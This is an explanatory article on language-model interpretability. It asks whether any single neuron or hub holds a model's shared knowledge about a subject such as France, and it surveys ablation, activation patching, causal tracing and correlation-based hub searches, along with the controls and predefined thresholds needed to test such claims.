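# Testing whether a single component in a language model holds shared knowledge

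## Components, hubs and distributed representations

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every word or word piece that might come next. Doing this well requires a great many facts, and people often describe the facts about a subject as stored in one place in the model, such as a particular neuron, a layer or a central hub. They might say, for example, that one node holds the model's information about France. Researchers can check the consequences of such a claim because they can change any number in the model.

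A component is any part of a model that a researcher can single out and change, from one weight up to a whole layer. A hub is a component that many different uses of the same knowledge depend on for its content. A model would depend on a hub for France to answer questions about the country's capital, currency and neighbours, in English or in Chinese. In a distributed representation, by contrast, many components carry the knowledge jointly and none holds it alone.

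### From the prompt to "Paris"

Nearly all current language models are transformers. One example is Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta whose weights anyone can download. Given the prompt "The capital of France is", the model first splits the text into tokens, which are the words and word pieces in its vocabulary. Here each of the five words is one token. The model looks up a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token, and its 32 layers then add to that vector one after another. The running vector at each token's position is called the residual stream.

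Every layer has two blocks. The attention block consists of attention heads, and each head works out how relevant the earlier positions are to the current one and copies information across in proportion. The MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron) then works on each position separately. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the whole arrangement as a running sum:

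rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

Here rᵢ is the residual stream after layer i, aᵢ is the output of that layer's attention block, and mᵢ is the output of its MLP block. Each layer adds to the stream without overwriting it, so a later layer can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its opposite.

The prediction comes only from the last position, which started as "is". The model compares the final vector there with an output vector for each of its roughly 128,000 tokens, which gives each token t a score zₜ, called a logit. The softmax function turns each score into a probability by dividing exp(zₜ) by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. "Paris" should get the highest probability. The vector for "is" initially contained nothing about France, so an attention head has to move information from the position of "France", and some component has to supply the link to Paris before or after that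 move. The knowledge could therefore be stored at more than one place along this route.

The most popular candidate is a neuron, meaning a hidden unit of an MLP block. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 of them in each layer, about 459,000 in all. A neuron has a detecting vector d and a writing vector w. It takes the dot product of d with the residual stream, which is large when the two point the same way, and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function to get its activation, a single number. Then it adds the activation times w to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, stress that w is fixed, so only the amount added can vary. In most recent models, a neuron has two detecting vectors, a "gate" and an "up" vector, whose results are multiplied together. The activation can then be negative, in which case the neuron adds w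 reversed. Researchers call the positive and negative sides the neuron's two poles and often describe them separately.

A direction is a pattern across many units, for instance "up a little on unit 7, down on unit 912, up on unit 3,050". Every writing vector is a direction in the residual stream, and a concept can have its own direction even if no single number represents it. Single neurons are still better candidates for representing a concept than single numbers in the residual stream. Arora and colleagues suggest this is because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes training more likely to align concepts with neurons. In their tests on subject-verb agreement, they needed about 100 times fewer units to reproduce the model's behaviour when they picked neurons than when they picked numbers from the MLP blocks' outputs.

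The detecting and writing vectors are weights, numbers learned in training that then stay the same for every prompt. Activations exist only while the model processes text, and they vary by prompt and position. So "holds what it knows about France" can refer to either weights or activations. A neuron's weights may store a link from France to Paris even while the model processes a dumpling recipe, but its activation carries that link only when the text is suitable.

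Most experiments on such claims change a component's activation, by either ablation or transplant. Ablation removes the component's contribution. The researcher reruns a prompt such as "The capital of France is" with the component's activation set to zero, to its average over many texts, or to its value on another input. If "Paris" is no longer the top prediction, the component was necessary for this answer. In a transplant, also called activation patching, the researcher runs "The capital of Japan is" but replaces the component's activation with the one from "The capital of France is". If the answer changes from Tokyo to Paris, that activation contained enough information to distinguish the two countries.

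### Grandmother cells, hubs and patterns

Both views of how knowledge is stored are older than language models and come from thinking about brains. The extreme version of localism is the "grandmother cell", a nerve cell that fires only when you see or think of your grandmother. The name comes from a story that the neurophysiologist Jerome Lettvin told his students at MIT around 1969. In this imagined ablation experiment, a surgeon finds and destroys the cells that represent a man's mother, and the man loses the concept of her but is otherwise unaffected, as a localist would predict.

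Karalyn Patterson, Peter Nestor and Timothy Rogers set out a more moderate version, the hub-and-spoke account of semantic memory, in *Where Do You Know What You Know?* (2007). The spokes are brain regions that each handle one kind of information, such as how things look or sound. The hub, in the anterior temporal lobe near each temple, ties these together. Much of the evidence comes from semantic dementia, a disease in which this region wastes away. Patients lose their grip on what a thing is whether they see it, hear it or read its name, which is hard to explain if each sense has its own store of knowledge. The breadth of the loss is what supports a hub, since trouble with pictures alone would suggest a damaged spoke.

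The hub in this account is a region with a vast number of cells, and the account doesn't require any one cell to represent any one thing. Knowledge can be central at one scale and distributed at a smaller one. Likewise, in a language model, everything about France might pass through one layer without any single neuron in that layer representing France. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses the brain researchers' term more loosely, for a space of representations that different languages and kinds of data share.

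The classic statement of the opposite view is the chapter *Distributed Representations* (1986) by Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart. They define a distributed representation as one in which a pattern of activity over many units represents each thing, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many things. One advantage is that similar things can have similar patterns, so learning about one carries over to the other. For example, someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will think it more likely that gorillas do too. A code with four units, in which exactly two active units represent each country, illustrates the other advantages and the disadvantages.

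| Country | Units 1 to 4 | With unit 1 dead | Original patterns now closest |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1100 | 0100 | France, Egypt, Canada |
| Japan | 1010 | 0010 | Japan, Egypt, Norway |
| Brazil | 1001 | 0001 | Brazil, Canada, Norway |
| Egypt | 0110 | 0110 | Egypt |
| Canada | 0101 | 0101 | Canada |
| Norway | 0011 | 0011 | Norway |

Four units can represent four countries if each unit stands for one country, or six if each pair of units does. *The Story So Far*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses the same scheme to explain language models, with three neurons in which 1 and 2 together mean cat, 1 and 3 mean chair, and 2 and 3 mean bread. Three neurons form only three pairs, so pairing them adds no capacity, but n units form n(n−1)/2 pairs, which is almost 50 million for 10,000 units.

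Damage also has a different effect. With one unit per country, losing unit 1 would erase France and leave the others untouched. In this code, losing unit 1 makes France, Japan and Brazil each a three-way guess but erases none of them. Switching on unit 1 alone does not restore France either, because 1000 fits France, Japan and Brazil equally well. The drawback is that the code is ambiguous when two countries come up at once. France and Norway together activate all four units, as do Japan and Canada, or Brazil and Egypt, so the three pairs produce the same pattern.

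### Superposition

Superposition is the modern form of this idea. A network in superposition represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a direction nearly perpendicular to the others. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 exactly perpendicular directions, but if small overlaps are allowed, the number that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Even two directions picked at random typically overlap by only 1/√4096, or about 0.016, on a scale where 1 means identical.

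Small overlaps add up when many concepts are active together. With k others present, the noise in reading off any one concept is roughly √(k/4096), or about 0.05 for ten others and 0.49 for a thousand. Superposition is therefore useful only if concepts are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time. The concept of France is sparse because most text has nothing to do with France. Researchers have found that training small artificial networks does produce superposition when the inputs are sparse.

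If MLP blocks pack their concepts this way, there should be no dedicated node for France. France would be represented by a pattern across many neurons, each of which also helped represent many other subjects, so ablating one neuron would slightly weaken the representation of each subject. Individual neurons would also respond to seemingly unrelated things, as researchers observed for years. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) states that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding" and cites a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are called polysemantic. Many groups stopped studying neurons directly and instead trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the activations as a longer list of features with clearer meanings.

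Superposition is only one explanation for the polysemantic neurons that researchers observe, though. A network with enough neurons for all its concepts would have equally polysemantic neurons if it represented those concepts along directions that don't align with individual neurons.

### Neurons with one main job

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI startup Goodfire, reopened the question in October 2026 with *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he labels a working hypothesis. He now rejects a case he helped to build. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found the circuit that first illustrated superposition, in which a feature for cars in an image model seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They thought the model was storing the feature there for later neurons to decode. After looking again, Cammarata reports that no later neuron reads that combination. According to *Media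 Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, he also now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars have in common.

Cammarata reports that in preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, about 90 percent of neuron poles had one main function, another 7 percent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. Results in 2023 were much lower. The median neuron in Anthropic's small one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 on a rubric for interpretability, and a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He attributes the change to better tools and more modern models. He explains much of what still looks like a jumble by the way neurons develop during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself",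 which does not contain "iy", so someone who saw only the end state would call the neuron polysemantic.

Cammarata himself says that the 90 percent figure depends on choices such as how weak an activation still counts and whether closely related idioms in two languages are one thing or two. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, provide firmer measurements, though only for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model splits each MLP block into many small ones, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them. When the team ablated the weakest 92.2 percent of the expert neurons' activations on every pass, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9 percent. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied. Using only the description, a second model could distinguish passages that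 make the neuron fire from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This test is lenient, since random text seldom resembles what a neuron responds to. In a harder test, they ablated the neuron and substituted activations that a model had guessed from the description. This repaired 73 percent of the damage that such a substitution could fix. They acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic.

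Others are unconvinced. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University calls the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of a top model's workings. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) objects that larger models need more neurons for each token, even though they need a smaller share of their neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position in between. She expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greatest, but none among the neurons, because superposition everywhere would create too much noise. That would fit the sizes in Llama 3.1 8B, where all 32 layers share a stream of 4,096 numbers while each MLP block has its own 14,336 neurons.

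Even if Cammarata is right that nearly every neuron has one main job, it would not follow that France has a hub. A neuron has one job if a single short description covers when it fires and what it then adds. Whether it is a hub depends on what the rest of the model can no longer do without it. A model could have fifty neurons that anyone would label "France" and lose almost nothing when a researcher ablates one of them. Every answer about France could also depend on a component that no short description fits.

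*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B that adds the name John both when the prompt concerns who wrote the fourth Gospel and when it concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. Because the neuron adds the same thing in both cases, the connection between the Gospel and its author must lie at least partly in whatever makes the neuron fire. The fact that two unrelated facts share the neuron therefore doesn't show that it is a hub. Similarly, a neuron that adds "Paris" could be easy to interpret but hold little knowledge about France.

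Cammarata's own results on image models make a single neuron for France less likely in a large model. He trained versions of one network across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small versions had one neuron for many kinds of car, which many neurons for specific cars replaced in the larger versions. If language models change with size in the same way, a large one should have separate neurons for French wine, French kings and French football, each interpretable but none representing France as a whole. Shone and Dunlap's experiments on facts also suggest that knowledge is spread across neurons. They usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, and most of those neurons represented concepts related to that fact.

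## Turning a loose claim into predictions that can fail

The claim that one node holds what a model knows about France contains four unclear words: "node", "holds", "knows" and "one". The claim could be true of a model on one reading and false on another, so a researcher has to choose a reading before running any experiment.

### Four unclear words

A node could be a weight, a neuron, an attention head, a layer, an expert or a direction. The larger the unit, the easier the claim is to satisfy and the less we learn from it. The whole model trivially holds what it knows about France. Finding that knowledge in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B would narrow the search to one of 32 layers, and finding it in one neuron would narrow it to one of about 459,000. A pattern across 5,000 neurons is both a distributed representation and a single direction, so two researchers could agree on every measurement and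 still disagree about whether France has one node. Researchers have not settled the dispute over neurons and sparse autoencoders, so there is no default unit in the literature.

"Holds" is the most ambiguous word in the claim that a single component holds shared knowledge. A component might store the link from France to Paris, trigger the recall of a link stored in other components, pass on an answer found by other components, or do something the model needs for any answer. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts such claims into Judea Pearl's three levels. An association claim might be that a neuron is active when the text mentions France. An intervention claim might be that ablating the neuron makes "Paris" less likely, on average, over a set of prompts. A counterfactual claim concerns what would have happened on one particular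 prompt, and Joshi and colleagues also put claims of necessity and uniqueness at this level. They count "stores" and "encodes" as counterfactual language, although the experiments behind these words usually reach only the level of intervention. If changing a component changes the answer, the component influences the answer, but the fact may be stored elsewhere.

This mismatch seems to be common. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half allowed a stronger reading than the method supported. The figure is rough because Claude Opus 4.5, the language model that did the main labelling, flagged 53.5 percent of the claims but only 42 percent when they reran it with a fixed prompt. They stress that they measured wording, so the result doesn't mean half the findings are wrong.

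The word "knows" doesn't specify which facts count or how to ask for them. Facts about France include its capital, currency, wines, kings and style of cooking, but a test on the capital supports a claim only about the capital. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) test the same fact in up to six formats: continuing a sentence, filling in a blank, answering an open question, picking the right option, picking the wrong option, and judging whether a statement is true. A well-designed database would use the same record for all six, but they find that language models often rely on different parameters for different formats. A node could therefore be essential for open questions about the French capital and irrelevant to multiple choice.

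The claim that one node is responsible needs a threshold for how much of the model's behavior that node must account for. If ablating a neuron removed 95 percent of a model's preference for Paris over other cities, most people would accept the claim. At 5 percent hardly anyone would, and there is no natural cutoff in between.

### From a shared space to a central hub

The reception of *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* shows how a careful claim can become a loose one in a few small steps. In the paper, Wu and colleagues call the hub a "shared representation space" and turn the idea into a comparison that could come out either way:

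similarity(English sentence, its Chinese translation) > similarity(English sentence, unrelated Chinese sentence)

The difference was clearest in the middle layers, which they describe as acting as the hub. Their hub is a space spanning several layers and thousands of dimensions, and they don't propose that any single neuron or other small component is responsible.

MIT's news release *Like human brains, large language models reason about diverse data* (2025) describes models as processing different kinds of data "in a central, generalized way", with English as a "central medium". The trade magazine Lab Manager then republished the text as *Large Language Models Reason About Diverse Data like Humans Do*, under a subheading about inputs coming together "in a central hub". A reader could easily conclude from this wording that the hub is a single node.

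These phrases are defensible, and Wu and colleagues chose the word "hub" themselves. But a central hub suggests a part that someone could remove, while a shared space describes how representations relate to each other. The comparison above could hold even if a model stored the link from France to Paris twice, once for English and once for Chinese, and wrote both results into the same space. In the news release, Wu says that "the model doesn't need to duplicate that knowledge across languages". That is a good reason to expect sharing, but similar representations can't show whether the model has avoided the duplication.

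### Six rival accounts

Suppose a researcher has found a component that seems to matter for France. There are at least six accounts of what it might be:

- Hub: the component itself supplies the facts about France, and every use of those facts depends on it.
- Access point: the component responds to France and triggers recall, while other components store the facts.
- Relay: the component forwards a finished answer, like an attention head that copies "Paris" to the last position.
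- General support: the component does something that every prompt needs, such as keeping the residual stream at a normal scale.
- Redundant copies: several components each store the same facts, and any one of them is enough.
- Distributed store: many components each supply a small part of each fact.

More than one account can be right about the same model. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) argue that single neurons in the early layers of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B "gate access to distributed factual circuits". If so, the knowledge would be spread across many components, but access to it would depend on single neurons.

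Four experiments can help distinguish the accounts. The researcher can ablate the component on ordinary questions about France, then repeat the ablation in other formats and languages. The researcher can also transplant the component's activation from "The capital of France is" to the matching position in "The currency of X is", where X is a meaningless placeholder. The fourth experiment is to edit the component's weights to make the model name Lyon as the capital. The table gives the expected result under each account.

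| Account | Ablation | Transplant into "The currency of X is" | Ablation in another format or language | Edit from Paris to Lyon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | Facts about France disappear, facts about Japan stay | "euro" | Same loss | Lyon in every format, currency unchanged |
| Access point | Facts about France disappear, facts about Japan stay | "euro" | Same loss | No record of the capital to edit here; changing what the component triggers affects all facts about France |
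| Relay | Answers about many countries disappear | "Paris" | Loss only where the answer takes the same route | Lyon only on that route |
| General support | Everything gets worse, including grammar | No sign of France | Same general damage | Unrelated text changes too |
| Redundant copies | Little or no loss | "euro" | Little or no loss | Other copies still supply Paris |
| Distributed store | Slight loss, for France and other subjects | "euro" slightly more likely | Slight loss | Little change, unless the edit is large enough to disturb other subjects |

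Ablation alone can't distinguish a hub from an access point, and it barely distinguishes redundant copies from a distributed store. The transplant helps with the second distinction, because one complete copy should bring back the euro and one small part of a distributed store should not. It also distinguishes a relay from a hub if the two prompts contain different questions. A relay would forward "Paris" even though the answer should be a currency. If both questions had been about capitals, a relay and a hub would both have produced "Paris".

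A hub and an access point are the hardest pair to tell apart because they differ only in the last column. Even a successful edit is weak evidence for a hub, since a strong enough new signal can override a fact that other components still store. Finding later components that each carry a single fact would favour an access point, but a set of relays could look much the same.

Copies of a fact may also not be interchangeable. Elhelo and colleagues distinguish the format-specific parameters they found from simple redundancy, and acknowledge that they didn't establish how many sets of parameters encode a fact within each format. If a model had one store for open questions and another for multiple choice, a researcher who tested only open questions would see a large loss from ablation and a successful transplant. The researcher would need to test another format to tell the store from a hub.

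### Why one test is not enough

Cutting a computer's power cable makes every file on it inaccessible, but the cable stores no files. It passes a test of necessity but fails a test of specificity, which requires other knowledge and abilities to stay intact, because the computer can't do anything else without power either. A researcher who ablates a component and tests the model only on questions about France could mistake a component the whole model depends on for a hub that holds knowledge about France.

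A component can also be necessary and specific without being sufficient. A customer who loses the key to a bank deposit box is locked out of that box and no other, but some boxes also need the bank's key to open. To be sufficient, a component must bring the knowledge back when the researcher supplies only its activation. Elhelo and colleagues test this by replacing "France" in the prompt with placeholder tokens and then restoring the chosen components' activations from a run with the original prompt. They caution that even when this works, other parameters may contribute to the fact.

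Sufficiency doesn't imply necessity either. If two backup disks contain the same photograph, either one is enough to restore it, so neither is necessary. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about transplants. Changing the answer through one set of components doesn't show whether another set could have changed it too.

Breadth is also required because a component can pass all three of these tests for only one kind of question. Suppose a library lost the card for Victor Hugo from its author catalogue. Readers could no longer find his books by looking up his name, other authors would be unaffected, and a replacement card would fix the problem. But readers could still find *Les Misérables* in the title catalogue, so the card would seem indispensable only to someone who always searched by author.

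The last requirement, concentration, is easy to confuse with necessity, but a component can be necessary for an answer while contributing little of the support for it. Suppose 51 neurons each add 0.3 to the logit of "Paris", for a total of 15.3, and the logit of "Lyon" is 15.1, so the model answers "Paris". Ablating any one of the neurons lowers the logit of "Paris" to 15.0, and the answer becomes "Lyon". Each neuron therefore passes a test of necessity that counts only right and wrong answers, though it contributes under 2 percent of the logit of "Paris". If these were the only two possible answers, ablating one neuron would lower the probability of "Paris" only from 55 to 48 percent. Researchers therefore need to measure how far the logits or probabilities move, and compare each component's contribution with the total.

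### What to fix before the experiment

A loose claim has so many possible readings that a researcher can nearly always find one that fits the results. Choosing the reading and the numerical thresholds in advance prevents this. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small transformers, argues that if a claim misses a threshold set before the analysis, it "cannot be silently re-scoped to a weaker form". *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four common families of interpretability methods on falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability, and finds that none meets all three standards.

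A version of the France claim that could fail might look like this:

> A named neuron in Llama 3.1 8B supplies 40 listed facts about France. Ablating it removes at least 80 percent of the model's above-chance accuracy on them, and transplanting its activation into prompts with a placeholder restores at least 80 percent of that accuracy. Both results hold for open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements, in English and Chinese. Ablation reduces accuracy on similar facts about other countries by at most 5 percent. The neuron accounts for more than half of the total effect of all neurons on the correct answers.

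The numbers are arbitrary, but an experiment can now fail to meet them. The claim includes the term "above-chance" because a model that has completely lost a fact will still answer a quarter of four-option questions and half of true-or-false questions correctly. Elhelo and colleagues allow for chance in setting their targets for ablation. On four-option questions, losing 80 percent of above-chance accuracy means a fall from 90 percent to 38 percent. If chance were ignored, an 80 percent loss would mean a fall to 18 percent.

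The fact set has to include facts that played no part in choosing the neuron. If the measured effects of all 459,000 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were normally distributed noise, the largest would still typically be more than 4.5 standard deviations above the average. The neuron with that effect would look impressive if it were tested on the same prompts used to choose it. Elhelo and colleagues search for components with five phrasings of each question and evaluate them with two others. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, goes further and divides the data into three parts: one for developing the method, one for settling remaining choices such as the layer, and one for a single final test. Eftekharizadeh also rules out choosing a layer because the intervention works there, since that would build the desired result into the selection.

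Controls take the most thought. Eftekharizadeh studied whether a model's explanation of its answer draws on what actually caused the answer. In the prompts, an expert endorsed a wrong option, which made three models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose it. In one model, Eftekharizadeh found a direction that tracked which option the expert had named. Intervening on this direction changed the model's predictions during the explanation more than intervening on a random direction with matching geometry did, which would normally count as a success. Eftekharizadeh then fitted another direction in the same way but with scrambled labels, so that it could not track the option. This direction reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the effect, so most of the effect did not depend on what the expert had said.

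For France, the equivalent control would be to repeat the whole search with the country labels shuffled and measure the effect of the neuron it selects. The researcher should also ablate neurons from the same layer that are about as important for text in general as the candidate neuron, and transplant activations from prompts about Germany. Eftekharizadeh recommends checking that the real intervention and the control change the activations by similar amounts, because a larger change can have a larger effect whatever it represents.

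A test of a neuron for France should compare France with closely related subjects, such as Belgium and Air France, as well as distant ones, such as Japan. In Yona and colleagues' list of candidate neurons, the same neuron ranks first for Madrid and for the football club Atlético de Madrid. They searched at the last token of each name, and both names end in "Madrid". A test that compared Madrid only with Tokyo would miss this overlap.

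Finally, the researcher has to decide which result would refute the claim. If ablating the neuron removes only 30 percent of the above-chance accuracy, the version above is false, and a new claim about ten neurons, for example, would need new data. Eftekharizadeh argues that a failed test shows only that the claim is "not established", since some untested direction or route could still carry the information. That caution suits weak effects like those in the study of explanations. But a hub should have a large effect, so if a test that could easily detect one finds almost nothing, that is real evidence against the tested neuron, though hardly any against the other 459,000. Testing a single neuron can't refute the claim that some node holds the shared knowledge about France, so the claim has to name a component or specify a procedure for finding one.

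## Finding the candidate component

Yona and colleagues searched Qwen2.5-7B for neurons that gate access to facts. The model has 28 layers of 18,944 neurons each, or 530,432 in all. The most direct way to find a neuron for France would be to ablate each one in turn and see which ablation most harms the model's answers about France. With 40 facts and five phrasings of each question, that would take about 106 million runs of the model. Researchers usually make a shortlist with a faster method, and the choice of method affects what kind of component ends up on it.

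### Following the gradient

A gradient is the rate at which a network's output changes when one number inside the network changes slightly. A single backward pass, a calculation also used in training, gives the gradients for all neurons. In attribution patching, the researcher multiplies each neuron's gradient by the change in activation that an ablation would cause. The product estimates the ablation's effect, assuming that the effect is proportional to the change in activation.

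That assumption can fail badly. Suppose "Paris" and "Lyon" are the only possible answers, and a neuron with an activation of 4 adds 1.5 to the lead of "Paris" for each unit of activation. The lead is then 6, and the probability of "Paris" is 99.8 percent. Ablating the neuron would reduce that probability to 50 percent. But attribution patching predicts a loss of only 1.5 percentage points, because the probability is so close to its ceiling that small changes in the neuron's activation hardly affect it.

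Integrated gradients reduce this error by measuring the gradient at several points between zero and the normal activation. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, used them to score neurons:

Attr(w) = w̄ ∫₀¹ ∂P(αw̄)/∂w dα

Here w̄ is the neuron's normal activation, and P(αw̄) is the probability of the correct answer when the neuron has a fraction α of that activation. The exact integral equals P(w̄) − P(0), which is the probability lost when the neuron is set to zero. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral with 20 steps, which would give a loss of about 46 points in the example above.

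"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" describes a search of BERT, an early Google model that fills in blanks, for the neurons behind 27,738 facts, such as the capital of Ireland. The researchers scored each neuron by its estimated contribution to the probability of the correct answer. For each prompt, they kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the top one. They then kept only those that passed for most phrasings of the same fact, to remove neurons that respond to the wording. Setting the remaining neurons to zero reduced the probability of the correct answer by 29 percent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 percent. When the researchers selected neurons by activation alone, zeroing them reduced the probability by only 1.5 percent.

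The search left an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact, but Dai and colleagues had adjusted the filter for each relation until the average was between 2 and 5. The average is therefore not evidence that BERT concentrates each fact in a few neurons, and ablating the knowledge neurons left 71 percent of the correct answer's probability intact.

"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" also scored neurons only at the blank, where BERT produces its answer. Two facts with the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while facts with different relations shared 0.09. The search could not have found a component at the position of "France" that supplied both the capital and the currency, because it didn't cover that position.

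### Restoring one state at a time

Causal tracing searches every position. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced it with prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". It takes three kinds of run:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researcher saves all its activations.
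2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so the model usually gets the answer wrong.
3. In the restored run, the researcher adds the same noise but puts back one saved state, meaning the residual stream at one layer and one position.

The indirect effect of a state is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Meng and colleagues averaged this effect over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the best single state at the end of the subject's name, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of that loss. Restoring only MLP contributions at that position recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

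Nearly half is a lot for one state, but its 1,600 numbers contain everything the first 15 layers have computed about the Space Needle. The result shows that information about the subject passes through this point, not that the model stores it there. Meng and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the outputs of the MLP blocks at that position held at their corrupted values. Restoring a state in the lowest layers no longer helped, while restoring one in the higher layers worked almost as well as before. The MLP blocks in the middle layers must therefore add something that the early states lack.

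Meng and colleagues propose that the middle MLP layers recall facts about the subject and that attention later copies the result to the last position. They conjecture that any of these layers could store any given fact. This narrows the search to a range of layers and a position but does not identify a single node. Whether tracing finds the best place to edit a fact is a separate question.

The choice between ablating and restoring also matters when a model holds redundant copies of the same knowledge. If there are two copies, an ablation search gives each a score near zero, so a researcher could miss both. A tracing search gives both a high score, but the researcher could still mistake one of them for the only store.

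### Ranking units by their connections

In network science, a hub is a node with many connections, such as a major airport. In *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) looked for hubs in language models. As a model reads a text of 256 to 1,024 tokens, each unit in a layer produces a series of activations, one per token. They calculated the Pearson correlation between every pair of series, which is 1 when two units rise and fall in perfect proportion and 0 when there is no linear relationship. A unit's degree measures how strongly it correlates with all the others, and the units with the highest degree are the hubs.

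A small network given only these correlations could predict about 90 percent of the variation in how well the language model did on different texts, compared with less than 45 percent for one given the activations. The hubs were stable across texts. Zheng and colleagues picked the 50 units with the highest average degree in two Qwen2.5 models and found that nearly 40 of them were hubs for every text they tried.

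They then set the top 1 percent of hubs in a middle layer to zero at every token and tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question on subjects from law to physics. Zeroing random units reduced accuracy by less than 1 percent, and zeroing the most active units reduced it by at least 20 percent. Zeroing the hubs reduced accuracy the most in all five models.

| Qwen2.5 model | Units set to zero | Drop in accuracy | Starting score if accuracy fell to 25 percent |
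|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | about 9 | 45.4 percent | 46 percent |
| 1.5B | about 15 | 57.5 percent | 59 percent |
| 3B | about 20 | 61.6 percent | 65 percent |
| 7B | about 36 | 66.6 percent | 75 percent |
| 14B | about 51 | 69.8 percent | 83 percent |

These appear to be relative drops. The last column shows the original score each model would have had if losing its hubs had reduced it to chance, and these scores are close to what Qwen2.5 models of these sizes normally get. So the damage probably grows with size only because larger models start with higher scores. Losing nine units seems to be enough to reduce the smallest model to chance.

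This strongly suggests that a few units can be necessary for almost everything a model does, but there are three reasons it is only weak evidence that those units hold knowledge.

Zheng and colleagues use "neurons" to mean individual numbers in the residual stream. They list 896 per layer for the 0.5B model and 5,120 for the 14B model, which are the lengths of the residual vectors. Each of these numbers has no detecting or writing vector of its own. Every earlier layer can add to it, so setting it to zero in a middle layer erases contributions from many components at once.

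Second, two units can be correlated without either affecting the other, for example because both respond to commas. A single unusual token can also produce a high correlation. If two units vary independently over 256 tokens, except that both jump by 50 standard deviations on the same token, their correlation will be about 0.9. He, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Graph Probing of Vision–Language Models*, apply the same method to models that also process images and say that the correlations are not "a literal wiring diagram". They did test one strongly correlated pair in each of two models by overwriting one unit's activation. Copying in the partner's activation did little harm, random values did more, and the partner's activation with its sign reversed did the most. But when two units' activations nearly match, copying one into the other changes little and reversing the sign changes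 a lot, so the same ordering could appear even if neither unit affects the other.

Third, a unit that is a hub on every input may carry no specific information. Zheng and colleagues found average correlation patterns for ten academic subjects that all correlate above 0.9 with one another, so the network looks much the same whether the text is about mathematics or law. In experiments by He and colleagues, both strengthening and weakening a few hubs made models worse at naming colours and counting objects, which is how a component that provides general support would behave. We would expect strengthening a component that held facts about France to bring France into the answers without making the model worse at counting objects.

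Correlations between whole groups of units have the same limitation. In *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) used independent component analysis, a technique from brain imaging that separates mixed signals into sources that are as independent as possible. They applied it to MLP outputs to find groups of units that are active together. Masking key groups, typically less than 2 percent of the units, seriously impaired the models. They also compared ten template groups with groups from new texts. Their match counts total 2,716 for GPT-2, 648 for Qwen2.5-3B and only 19 for the larger ChatGLM3-6B. They suggest that functions are split among more groups in larger models, so ten templates are too few.

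For the France claim, researchers could make better use of correlations by looking for units whose degree rises when the text is about France and does not change when it is about Belgium. In mixture-of-experts models, they can similarly compare the experts that different prompts activate.

### Every ranking has a winner

Noise alone will give some of the 530,432 neurons high scores. Suppose a researcher accepts every neuron whose score would occur by chance at most once in 1,000 times. About 530 neurons will pass even if none is related to France. If exactly one neuron is the node for France and it also passes, a neuron picked at random from the list has about a 1 in 531 chance of being the right one.

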